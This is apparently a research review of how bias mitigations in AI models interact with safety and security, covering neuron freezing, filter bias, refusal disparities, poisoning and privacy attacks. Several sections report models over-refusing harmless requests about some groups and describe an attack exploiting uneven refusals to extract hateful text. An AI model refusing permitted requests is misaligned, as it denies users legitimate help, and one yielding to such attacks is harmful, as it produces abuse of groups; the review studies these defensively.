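Binkyte and colleagues propose modelling cause and effect so that developers can block only the unjustified ways in which group membership affects an answer. A medical model could then ignore gender except where disease risk really differs by gender. They support the proposal with published examples and a simulation on invented data. Someone still has to decide which influences are justified.

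In CrossRiskEval and ConflictEval, the side effects of a fix changed with the model and the order in which the fixes were applied, even though the goals stayed the same. These differences must come from the models and the training, so incompatible goals cannot be the main reason for the conflicts, and better training might avoid some of them.

### Freezing the neurons that cause the conflict

The most common way to combine two mitigations is to train for both goals at once, for example by giving minority groups more weight during adversarial training. Duddu and colleagues found in their survey that this often makes the model less accurate or the mitigations less effective, and that researchers have struggled to extend it beyond two mitigations. Methods that protect only the relevant parts of the model are designed to avoid these losses.

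In Conflict-Aware Freezing, Meng and colleagues first find the neurons with opposite effects on the two risks, as described above. They then keep the weights that determine when each of these neurons activates and what it passes on at their original values, and train the rest of the model as usual. A frozen neuron can still behave differently, because the layers before it may send it different inputs.

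The table compares freezing with the earlier restoration test. Restoration figures refer to the signal word, and freezing figures to the actual benchmark.

| Model and mitigation | Risk that rose | Neurons | Increase reversed by restoring | Increase offset by freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, debiasing | Judgements about privacy | 52 | 30.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 1B, unlearning | Compliance with harmful requests | 83 | 94.8% | 63.4% |
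| Llama 8B, debiasing | Judgements about privacy | 82 | 21.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemma 2B, debiasing | Judgements about privacy | 165 | 83.9% | 196.4% |
| Llama 8B, unlearning | Failure to recognise stereotypes | 82 | 49.2% | 100.0% |

In the smallest model, 52 neurons are about 0.04% of those the team considered, so the method restricts training very little. The team trained each frozen version until it met the same target as the original mitigation. General knowledge scores stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the unmitigated models.

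The two most impressive figures need some caution. The 100% refers to a tiny increase, from 0.590 to 0.599. The 196.4% means that the Gemma model ended up with a lower privacy risk (0.262) than before any mitigation (0.319). Preventing an increase cannot by itself push a risk below its starting point, so something else in the training must have changed. The team did not compare the results with those from freezing the same number of randomly chosen neurons, a comparison that would show whether the choice of neurons matters.

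### Penalising training that pushes back

Meng and colleagues designed a different method for mitigations that follow one another, called Conflict-Triggered Directional Retention. It works in three steps:

1. Before the second mitigation, record how far the first one moved the model along the risk direction (a) on a fixed set of examples.
2. During the second mitigation, keep measuring how far the model has moved along the same direction since then (b).
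3. If a and b have opposite signs, add a penalty to the quantity that the training tries to minimise.

For each layer, the penalty is:

penalty = Σ max(0, −a × b)² / Σ(a²)

The penalty gives more weight to layers that mattered more in the restoration test. It is zero for movement in the same direction as the first mitigation or in an unrelated direction, so the second mitigation can still take effect.

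The team tried this on six of the eight pairs where protection had weakened. The table shows the relative regression rate, which is the share of the first gain that is lost. A negative rate means the first risk fell further. NPO is an unlearning method that trains the model to avoid the unwanted answers.

| Model | First mitigation | Second mitigation | Rate without penalty | Rate with penalty | Second mitigation's gain kept |
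|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Refusal training | Unlearning (RMU) | 0.310 | −0.053 | 99.5% |
| Llama 1B | Refusal training | Unlearning (NPO) | 0.228 | −0.434 | 97.8% |
| Gemma 2B | Refusal training | Unlearning (NPO) | 0.697 | 0.000 | 96.9% |
| Gemma 7B | Adversarial training | Unlearning (NPO) | 0.222 | −0.439 | 100.0% |
| Qwen 7B | Unlearning (NPO) | Adversarial training | 0.045 | 0.000 | 100.5% |
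| Qwen 7B | Debiasing | Adversarial training | 0.526 | −0.077 | 100.9% |

The penalty removed the loss in all six pairs and reduced the second mitigation's gain by at most about 3%. In the earlier small Llama example, unlearning (NPO) after refusal training raised the share of harmful answers to 51.0%. Based on the published rate, the penalty would have cut that share to about 39%.

Blocking the pushback prevented the loss of protection, which strengthens the case that pushing back causes the loss. But the team did not try the same penalty on a random direction, so any penalty that holds the model closer to its earlier state might help. The last pair in the table is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because its two mitigations relied on entirely different layers. The team suggests that large updates may have disturbed general-purpose parts of the model that the debiasing also needed.

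### What can selected cases show?

Both teams chose their cases after seeing which risks had gone up. Such cases can show that a mechanism exists and that a repair is possible, but not how many conflicts the mechanism explains or how well the repair would work on a randomly chosen conflict.

Choosing cases with a large increase also tends to make a repair look more effective than it is. Chance affects every training run, and the worst side effects are likely to be partly due to bad luck, so training the same model again could reduce them even without a repair. A fair test would train both the repaired and the unrepaired version several times and compare the averages, ideally using models that weren't used to develop the method.

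A repair could also worsen the third kind of risk. Both teams report results only for the risk they targeted and the one they wanted to protect, so a model that forgets private data and keeps its refusals might have become less fair. The methods also require the model's weights and a copy from before the mitigation, so in practice only developers can use them on closed models. An outside assessor can ask whether a developer tried such a repair, then test the repaired model for all three kinds of finding.

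### Predicting a conflict before training

Testing every combination of mitigations is expensive. Duddu and colleagues developed a quick check, Def\Con, that predicts whether a later mitigation will make an earlier one ineffective. It asks up to four questions:

1. Do both mitigations act at the same stage, that is, before, during or after training? If so, go to question 2, and otherwise to question 3.
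2. Does the later mitigation change the whole model or all of the data? If so, expect a conflict, because it will probably overwrite the earlier one. If not, the two should be compatible.
3. Does the earlier mitigation make use of a weakness in the model? If not, the two should be compatible.
4. Does the later mitigation remove that weakness, either on purpose or as a side effect? If so, expect a conflict.

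Watermarking illustrates the later questions. A model's owner can plant a hidden pattern in the training data, then identify a stolen copy of the model by how it responds to that pattern. The pattern works like a backdoor, which is normally a security weakness. Adversarial training suppresses backdoors, so it also weakens the watermark. Def\Con predicts this conflict, which earlier experiments had found.

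Duddu and colleagues scored Def\Con by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on compatible pairs of mitigations and its accuracy on conflicting pairs. On eight pairs from published studies, Def\Con identified four of the five compatible pairs and all three conflicting ones, for a score of 90%. A simpler rule, which treats mitigations as compatible whenever they act at different stages, scored 40%. The researchers had also used published studies to refine Def\Con, so their 30 new pairs are a better test. On those, Def\Con scored 86% and the simpler rule 36%.

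All 30 involved image classifiers, and none combined two mitigations that both act during training, such as a fairness constraint and adversarial training. Developers who repeatedly retrain a language model usually do combine such mitigations, and Def\Con would predict a conflict almost every time because each round changes the whole model. But in ConflictEval, most such pairs did not conflict, and in many the later mitigation strengthened the earlier one. For language models, Def\Con can suggest which combinations to examine, but developers still have to measure them.

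## When do content safety measures treat groups unequally?

Content safety measures treat groups unequally when they react to something associated with a group, such as a word, a dialect or a type of image, instead of to the harm itself. Researchers have found this in training data filters, guard classifiers and models' refusals. As a result, a filter may block too much of a group's harmless speech, or a model may too readily write attacks on the group.

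### How a filter for sexual images removed women

In one of the best-documented cases, from 2022, OpenAI was preparing its image generator DALL·E 2 and used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images. It set strict cut-offs because it is easier to train a model on something later than to remove what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the images, most of which did not break OpenAI's content policy.

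To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image generator, one on the filtered images and one on the unfiltered images. The filtered version produced less explicit content but also sometimes drew fewer women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, while the filtered version drew almost only men.

The captions showed the same bias. Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI thought that the original images may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often and that the classifiers may have been biased.

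If the two words had been equally common before filtering, the share of "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to about 48%. That drop seems too small to explain the pictures of CEOs. Either the filters removed more women from some kinds of image than from others, or the model exaggerated the imbalance. OpenAI published no counts of the men and women in the generated pictures.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving more weight to the kinds of image that the filters had removed most. It uses cats and dogs as an example. Suppose a dataset has 100 photos of each, and a filter removes 50 cats and 75 dogs. A model trained on the remaining 50 cats and 25 dogs would probably draw cats twice as often as dogs. Counting each remaining dog photo twice restores the balance.

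For real images, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and set the weight as follows:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept this classifier weak so that it would learn broad categories of images and not just copy the filter's decisions.

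With the weights, "woman" was probably 1% less frequent than in the original data and "man" 1% more frequent. This is uncertain because the sentence that reports the result appears to swap the earlier figures, giving 14% for "man" and 6% for "woman". Either way, the gap shrank from eight percentage points to two. The retrained model's pictures were also much closer to those of the unfiltered model.

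Reweighting corrects only the bias that the filter added. The unfiltered model also drew mostly male CEOs, and OpenAI did not try to change that. The explicit images stayed out of the training data, so reweighting should not have made the model much less safe, but OpenAI did not report how much explicit content the reweighted model produced.

For the next version, OpenAI loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). OpenAI says this reduced the bias against generating women but gives no figure. It could loosen the data filters partly because other safeguards, including a classifier that checks finished images, could catch what they missed. Even so, the people in DALL·E 3's pictures were disproportionately white, young and female by default.

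### How a filter comes to react to a group

Text classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. If most of the examples that mention gay people are insults, a classifier may treat the word "gay" as a sign of harm. The labels can also be biased. Mire and colleagues cite evidence that tweets in African American Language are more likely to be labelled "offensive".

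To see how this affects error rates, suppose a filter blocks every message that scores 0.7 or more, and mentioning a certain group adds 0.1 to the score.

| Type of message (1,000 of each) | Score of 0.7 or more without the mention | Score from 0.6 to just under 0.7 without the mention | Blocked without the mention | Blocked with the mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 20 | 60 | 2% | 8% |
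| Hateful | 800 | 100 | 80% | 90% |

Mentioning the group quadruples the false positive rate, but the filter also catches more hate against the group. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 for messages that mention the group would return the false positive rate to 2%, but the filter would again miss 20% of the hateful messages.

The two harms therefore need opposite fixes. A filter that too often blocks a group's harmless speech should be more lenient, and one that misses attacks on the group should be stricter. To reduce both harms, developers need a classifier that better distinguishes harmless messages from hateful ones.

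*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes earlier research in which toxicity detectors rated African American English as more toxic than equivalent standard English, and standard debiasing techniques did not remove the difference.

### Harmless speech that filters block too often

Stranisci and colleagues tested four training-data filters and three guard classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mention each group.

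| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual terms | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| List of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

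All three guard classifiers flagged mentions of women and transgender people more often, although their developers work on different continents and define harm differently. Of the four data filters, two showed little difference and a third, the slur list, flagged mentions of transgender people less often.

The rates are so high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four data filters had already flagged. This selection may also distort the comparison between groups. Sentences about transgender people contained a listed sexual term much more often than sentences about cisgender people, so the guard classifiers may have been reacting partly to sexual content, not only to the mention of the group. As with DALL·E 2, it is hard to tell whether the bias comes from the classifiers or the source material.

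The most extreme result probably has a similar explanation. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans and only 6.5% of those mentioning Western Europeans. But 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans contained a listed sexual term, so many may come from sexual websites.

Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those the data filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guard classifiers flagged. These are not normal false positive rates, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

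Commercial filters have similar gaps. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested four of them: OpenAI's moderation filter, two from Google (Perspective and Cloud Natural Language) and one from the company Clarifai. They used public comments labelled by the group they mention, and measured the difference in flag rates:

gap = |P(flagged | minority group) − P(flagged | majority group)|

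OpenAI's filter had the largest gaps, at 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. Among comments that also mentioned gender, the gap grew to 17.1 points for sexual orientation and 10.4 for ethnicity. An audit that checks one characteristic at a time can therefore miss the largest differences.

But this measure doesn't show which group the filter flags more often, and it counts correct flags along with mistakes. If comments about gay people contain more real abuse, even an accurate filter will have a gap. Achara and Chhabra partly controlled for this by repeating the comparison on comments with a negative view of the group, and OpenAI's filter still scored worst.

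A filter with a small gap can still be a poor one. Google's Cloud Natural Language filter had almost no gap, but it flagged far more comments than the others. A useless filter that flagged comments at random would also have no gap. The size of the gap also depends on the cut-off for flagging a comment. When Achara and Chhabra raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, Perspective's gaps shrank and Cloud Natural Language's grew.

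OpenAI's filter had larger gaps between groups but was not more secure. Minor edits to the comments changed the share it flagged by 20 to 32 percentage points, the largest shift among the four filters, although some of the edits had made the comments less harmful. The test used an older version of the filter, text-moderation-007.

Models themselves can also refuse harmless messages about some groups more often than others. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models (their tables list 22) on four public test sets. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about 13 groups. It refused 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. The related Llama 3 8B refused to answer a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

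Comparing total refusal rates would be misleading if the test set has more harmful prompts about some groups than others. Suppose a model treats two groups alike, refusing 80% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless prompts about each. If 60% of the prompts about the first group are harmful and 40% of those about the second, the model will refuse 52% of all prompts about the first group and 38% of those about the second. Al Hasan and Biswas recalculated the rates as if every group had the same mix. This changed no rate in their table by more than 1.2 percentage points, so ToxiGen seems fairly well balanced.

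Their figures for harmless prompts are also fairly reliable. Two language models classified the responses independently, and the resulting refusal rates for Llama 3.1 8B were 8.6% and 8.7%.

### Attacks that models are too willing to write

A model can refuse to insult one group and agree to insult another. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with 800 requests for demeaning content. They inserted each of 41 groups into every request and gave the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

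On average, the models refused requests about Mexicans, transgender people and Jews more often than requests about any other group in the same category. They complied most often with requests to attack Americans, Canadians, French people, men, women and Taoists. All three models also complied more often with requests targeting heterosexual people than with those targeting people of any other sexual orientation.

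Khorramrouz and Levy used chi-square tests, which show whether differences are likely to be due to chance but not how large they are. A measure called Cramér's V puts the size on a scale from 0 (all groups get the same mix of responses) to 1 (the group completely determines the response). With n responses of three types (refusal, partial refusal and compliance), the formula is:

V = √(χ² / 2n)

The published results imply a Cramér's V of about 0.33 for gender in Llama (χ² = 867, n = 4,000). In GPT-4o it was 0.04, and the difference between genders was not significant. For nationality, V was about 0.23 in Llama and 0.17 in GPT-4o. The differences are real in most cases, but their size depends a lot on the model.

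Unequal refusal is a security finding as well as a fairness finding, because weaker protection for one group can also endanger the others. This is a problem even for people who might defend stronger protection for groups that face more hatred and violence. Khorramrouz and Levy showed that an attacker could exploit the difference in protection to get Llama to write hateful text about groups that it had refused to attack directly. Two annotators reviewed 500 attempts and on average judged 89.5% of them successful, though some of the resulting text was milder than the original.

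One fix is to make the model refuse more attacks on the less protected groups, but if it does this by reacting to the names of more groups, it will also refuse more harmless messages about them. Khorramrouz and Levy recommend judging a request by its content and intent instead.

Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) across models between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers. On the OR-Bench test set, Airavata, a small Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones, so a model can do well on both.

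One group can suffer both harms at once. Of the 13 groups in ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B refused harmless prompts about Jewish people most often. It also gave harmful answers to 0.19% of the harmful prompts about them, the second-highest rate, compared with 0.20% for women and 0.04% for Muslims. Simply making the model stricter or more lenient would worsen one of the two problems.

The differences in harmful answers are much less certain than those in over-refusal. Rates of 0.19% and 0.04% correspond to only about 19 and 4 answers. The two judges also disagreed widely on what counts as harmful, with one putting the model's overall rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%.

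Al Hasan and Biswas's own table gives little support to their conclusion that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Airavata gave harmful answers to 9.0% of harmful prompts about people with mental disabilities, compared with 2.6% for Asian people. But no disability group was clearly the worst protected in any other model, and in DeepSeek-R1-7B the two disability groups had the lowest rates of harmful answers.

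### Does preference training reduce bias or hide it?

Two studies from 2024 found that training a model on people's preferences between answers can increase its bias or make it harder to see.

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, described earlier, most of the increase in agreement with stereotypes came in the first stage of training, when the model learns to imitate preferred answers. It learns from comparisons between better and worse answers only after that. Checking whether the preferred answers tend to agree with users might therefore prevent much of the increase.

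In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) reported the experiments mentioned earlier, in which models were biased against African Americans when only dialect implied their race. They gave 12 models texts in African American English and in standard English, many with the same meaning, and asked what the writer was like. They then compared the answers with the stereotypes Americans reported in a series of studies that began in 1933.

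The models' judgements of African American English speakers were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans in those studies. The models also matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty for them more often in hypothetical murder cases.

The difference between how models responded to the dialect and how they answered direct questions about African Americans was greatest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models trained with human feedback. Their strongest associations with African Americans were all positive, while their strongest associations with the dialect were all negative. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the training hid the bias without removing it. In ConflictEval, by contrast, adversarial training reversed part of the effect of debiasing.

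Newer studies have found mixed results. *Dialect vs Demographics* tested Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, two open models from 2025, on 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated the user's identity, while others gave the instruction in a dialect. Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user claimed to be a Black man than when he claimed to be a white man. It refused far less often when the prompt used a dialect and didn't state an identity.

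The paper's counts suggest that the drop it calls a "dialect jailbreak" occurred mainly because stating an identity increased refusals. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright. In the rest, Gemma avoided the task in some other way, for example by asking for the full prompt. It did this 630 times when the user claimed to be a Black man, 116 times when the user wrote in African American English and 95 times for standard English with no stated identity. African American English therefore did not make Gemma more compliant than standard English did. Some of the refusals may have reflected confusion about the task rather than caution.

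The study also found that Gemma and Qwen gave slightly more negative answers to dialect speakers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference from standard English was 0.006 for African American English and 0.016 for Singaporean English. This fits the idea that models are more careful when a user names a group, but the effect is very small.

Measured bias also depends on how the test presents the texts. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) asked models to rate the people who wrote tweets with the same meaning in two dialects, either separately or together. The bias was stronger when the models compared them directly. An audit that presents texts one at a time could therefore underestimate bias in uses that involve comparison, such as ranking job applicants.

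Of the 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested, 12 were significantly less accurate on African American Language than on standard English, which can weaken safety as well as fairness. When a user asked in standard English for a partner's phone PIN, one model scored the refusal above the answer that gave the PIN, but it reversed that ranking when the question and both answers were in African American Language.

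However, automatic rules translated these texts into African American Language, and awkward translations may explain part of the result. All 17 reward models scored standard English higher on the translated texts, but on pairs written by people, 11 of the 17 scored African American Language higher, although most of these differences were small. That test is not fully comparable either, because the models scored each text without the question that would normally accompany it. Repeating the accuracy test with questions and answers written by speakers of the dialect would help show how much of the bias is real.

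## When does reducing bias weaken safety or security?

Reducing bias most clearly weakens security when a classifier must be equally accurate for groups of very different sizes. Each record from a small group then has more influence on the model, so an attacker gains more by corrupting those records, and the model may memorise them. Experiments on language models have mostly measured other side effects, such as data leaks and harmful answers.

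### Why a small group's records become a weak point

Many fairness methods for classifiers enforce equalized odds, which means that among people with the same true outcome, the model must be wrong equally often for each group. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, allow a small gap δ:

max over y of |P(wrong | group A, true outcome y) − P(wrong | group B, true outcome y)| ≤ δ

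For example, a model that predicts reoffending would have to wrongly flag the same share of Black defendants as white defendants among those who did not reoffend, and miss the same share of each group among those who did.

The formula compares rates, so it gives both groups the same weight whatever their size. If 1,000 people in one group reoffended and 100 in the other, one extra mistake changes the first group's rate by 0.1 percentage points and the second group's by 1 point. In ordinary training, the two mistakes would count equally.

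Chang and colleagues tested how this affects data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts part of the training data. They used COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, and Adult, a census dataset for predicting income. The attacker added records equal to 10% of the clean training data. A weaker attacker could only choose which genuine records to add, while a stronger one could also give them false labels. The table shows the model's accuracy under the most damaging attack of each type.

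| Dataset | Training data | No fairness constraint | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Clean | 93.7% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 87.4% |
| COMPAS | Chosen genuine records added | 87.6% | 80.6% | 73.1% | 70.8% |
| COMPAS | False labels also allowed | 84.8% | 76.3% | 71.0% | 68.3% |
| Adult | Clean | 94.3% | 94.3% | 93.8% | 92.7% |
| Adult | Chosen genuine records added | 94.0% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 89.3% |
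| Adult | False labels also allowed | 89.3% | 85.5% | 80.9% | 81.1% |

With false labels, the unconstrained COMPAS model lost about 9 percentage points of accuracy and the model with δ = 0.01 lost more than 22. On Adult, the losses were 5 and 13 points. Always predicting the more common income bracket on Adult would be right about 81% of the time, so the attack left the stricter models with almost no useful skill.

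The group sizes help explain the damage. The smallest subgroup in COMPAS, people of one race with one outcome, had only about 152 of the 2,111 clean training records. The attacker added about 211 records, and in the most effective attack most of them belonged to this subgroup. If all of them had, they would have made up 58% of the subgroup. An unconstrained model can get the added records wrong, as the unconstrained models in the experiment did. If a constrained model did the same, its error rate would be far higher for the small subgroup than for the matching part of the larger group, which the constraint does not allow. It has to fit some of the corrupted records or make more mistakes elsewhere, and in the experiment the larger group lost the most accuracy.

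The attack also undid the fairness gains. On new data, the COMPAS model with a fairness constraint of δ = 0.01 had a fairness gap of 0.06 after clean training and up to 0.39 after poisoning. The poisoned model without a constraint had a gap of at most 0.28. An auditor who checked only the training data could miss the larger gap, because the constraint applies to that data.

These losses are probably larger than they would be in a real system. Chang and colleagues first removed the records that were hardest to classify, which were 40% of COMPAS and 10% of Adult. A similar model trained on all of COMPAS was right only 67% of the time, so it had much less accuracy to lose. The removed records went into the pool the attacker could choose from, and on COMPAS they made up 80% of it. The attacker also knew the training data, the type of model and the fairness constraint.

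### Pursuing fairness and robustness together

In *FR-Train*, Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020) kept the hard cases and used an attack that flipped the labels of 10% of the training data but was not tailored to fairness constraints. On COMPAS, an ordinary model's accuracy fell from 67.4% to 63.1%. Of three fairness methods, one fell from 68.0% to 57.0%, another from 68.2% to 61.2%, and the third stayed at 67.1%. On Adult, two of the three lost about as much accuracy as the ordinary model, while the other fell from 76.7% to 56.3%. The vulnerability therefore depends on the fairness method and not just on the goal of reducing bias.

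Roh and colleagues' own method trains for both goals at once by minimising

prediction error + λ₁ × group signal + λ₂ × corruption signal

The group signal measures how well a second network can guess a person's group from the model's predictions. The corruption signal measures how well a third network can distinguish the training records, with the model's predictions attached, from a small set of trusted records. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each goal. Records that look corrupted also count for less in training.

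With this method, accuracy on COMPAS fell only from 67.6% to 67.0% under attack, and the model stayed about as fair as before. Average accuracy over ten runs was lower, at 65.3%, compared with 67.1% for the best ordinary fairness method. Reducing the influence of suspect records first and debiasing afterwards was less reliable, and one such combination reached only 57.3%.

The main practical obstacle is the trusted data. Roh and colleagues used a set 5% the size of the training data and paid crowdworkers to label it, averaging up to 11 answers per record. If the crowdworkers share a bias against a group, the trusted set will contain it too.

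Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, used poisoning to make classifiers without a fairness constraint less fair, so dropping the constraint does not solve the problem either.

### Can a fairer model be easier to fool?

Evasion means changing an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Fairness constraints can make this easier by leaving more records close to the decision boundary, as described earlier. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, derive the effect for a simple model that separates two equally large groups with one cut-off. The groups' scores follow bell curves centred on −1 and 1. The first group has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a larger one, K. The model is equally accurate for both groups at

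cut-off = −1 + 2 / (K + 1)

If K is 5, the fair cut-off is about −0.67 and the most accurate one is about 0.79. The most accurate cut-off misclassifies 4% of the first group and 48% of the second, while the fair one misclassifies 37% of each. But the fair cut-off falls in the crowded middle of the first group's scores, where many are only just on the correct side. An attacker who could shift any score by 0.1 would turn about 2.3% of all predictions from right to wrong at the fair cut-off, compared with 0.8% at the most accurate one.

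In tests on image classifiers, fairness constraints increased this kind of error by up to 9%. However, the groups in these tests were the categories that the model had to predict. One model guessed people's ethnicity from their faces and had to be equally accurate for each ethnicity. In other tests, the groups were types of clothing or objects. The results show that balancing accuracy across predicted categories can make a classifier easier to fool with manipulated images, but not that a loan model becomes easier to fool when it treats men and women equally.

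Part of the problem comes from how training penalises mistakes. Under common penalties, a record far on the wrong side of the boundary counts for much more than one just across it, so a few hopeless cases can pull the boundary towards them. Tran and colleagues propose a capped penalty:

penalty = min(1, max(0, 1 − y × score))

Here y is 1 or −1, depending on the correct answer. With the cap, fair models were less vulnerable, but some conflict remained.

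### Does reducing bias expose people in the training data?

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a person's record was in the training data. This can itself be sensitive, for example if everyone in the data has a criminal record. Researchers usually measure the risk as

risk = (share of training records identified + share of other records ruled out) / 2

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

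Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained decision trees with and without equalized odds on five versions of three datasets, each divided into four subgroups. The constraint raised the privacy risk in 18 of the 20 subgroups. The largest increase, from 0.711 to 0.818, was in data on law students. Chang and Shokri call the affected students "unprivileged" because the model trained without the constraint was least accurate for them. Judging by the subgroup's size, 2.7% of the data, they were white students with the unfavourable outcome. So the people who lose privacy are not always from a disadvantaged group.

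An experiment on synthetic data suggests that memorisation is the cause. The constraint raised accuracy on the smallest subgroup's training records from 48% to 81%, but only from 42% to 54% on new records. The model had mostly memorised individual records rather than learning a pattern that applied to other members of the subgroup.

The fairness method may explain some of the extra risk on the real datasets. It trains a series of models and mixes their answers, which can fit the training data more closely than a single tree. In the law school data divided by gender, the original model already met the loosest fairness limit, yet the method still raised training accuracy from 95.9% to 97.6%. A better comparison would use the same mixing without the fairness limit.

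A different method, which adjusts predictions after training, reduced the risk for the smallest subgroup from 0.639 to 0.55. It did so by cutting accuracy for another subgroup from 85% to 48%, which equalised the error rates without making the model much more accurate for the smallest subgroup.

*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026), the newest and broadest study, finds no general rule. It tested five fairness methods on six real datasets, using decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees) and neural networks. The method Chang and Shokri used did poorly on single trees again, but in random forests it generally reduced the risk more than any other method. Other methods had small or inconsistent effects.

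The smallest subgroups remained the most exposed whichever method the team used. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this by approximating the effect of a person's record on the model's score for that person as proportional to 1/n, where n is the size of the subgroup. All else being equal, a record in a subgroup of 50 affects that person's score 20 times as much as a record in a subgroup of 1,000. The approximation assumes that the model learns about each group largely from that group's own records.

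Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, reduced the privacy risk to near the level of random guessing for most subgroups. But the model's accuracy fell below 5% in some subgroups. Some fairness scores still improved because the gaps between groups narrowed as accuracy fell. An assessor who saw only the fairness and privacy scores would have recorded a synergy, even though the model had become useless for some people.

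Keeping the biased model available after releasing a fair one can create another risk. *When Fairness Meets Privacy* (2023) examined more than 160 models and found that the fair ones resisted existing membership inference attacks surprisingly well, but that an attacker who could compare the biased and fair versions learned much more. Developers therefore have a reason to withdraw the biased version once they release the fair one.

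Researchers also disagree about attribute inference, in which an attacker tries to work out a sensitive detail such as someone's race. *SoK* cites proof that requiring equal rates of favourable decisions can make this harder, because the decisions then reveal less about people's groups. But in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (2022), Ferry and colleagues used the fairness constraint to improve an attacker's guesses. If an attacker knows that a model accepted equal shares of men and women in its training data, any guesses about people's gender that imply unequal shares must be partly wrong. Correcting such guesses made them significantly more accurate. Both results can be true, because the attack requires detailed knowledge of the fairness constraint and of the model's predictions for the people targeted.

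### How far do these results apply to language models?

The results apply most directly to guard classifiers, because they also sort inputs into categories. Suppose a developer wants a filter to have the same false positive rate for every dialect but has only a few hundred examples of one dialect. Anyone who could corrupt those examples might weaken the whole filter, for the same reason as in COMPAS. None of the studies described here tested this.

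Developers usually debias a chatbot by training it on new examples or changing its instructions, without a formula that forces error rates to match, so the poisoning results don't necessarily apply to chatbots. Memorising a small group's records doesn't explain the email leaks in CrossRiskEval, because those models must have learned the addresses before debiasing.

Developers can also steer a model away from bias without retraining it. In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Anthropic tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features, which are patterns of activity that seem to represent particular concepts. Moderate steering changed the model's bias scores without much loss of ability, while strong steering could make the model unusable. The side effects were hard to predict from what a feature seemed to represent. For example, a feature related to gender bias also affected age bias. A feature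 related to neutrality reduced bias on nine social dimensions with little loss in the abilities tested.

Anthropic's study compared bias with general ability, so it cannot show whether steering away from bias makes a model easier to attack. But the newer steering studies described earlier found unpredictable safety side effects, so an assessor should rerun the content safety and security tests whenever a developer changes the steering strength, even if the steered feature stays the same.

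### Gemini's inaccurate pictures

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. *The New York Times* reported that a request for German soldiers in 1943 produced images of people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people about three weeks after introducing the feature.

In a statement the next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, but had not allowed for requests where showing a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless requests.

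The case shows that a fairness mitigation can cause new failures when it ignores context. Variety makes sense when a user asks for a picture of someone walking a dog without saying who the person is, but not when the user asks for a specific historical army. A test set with both kinds of request could have revealed the problem before release.

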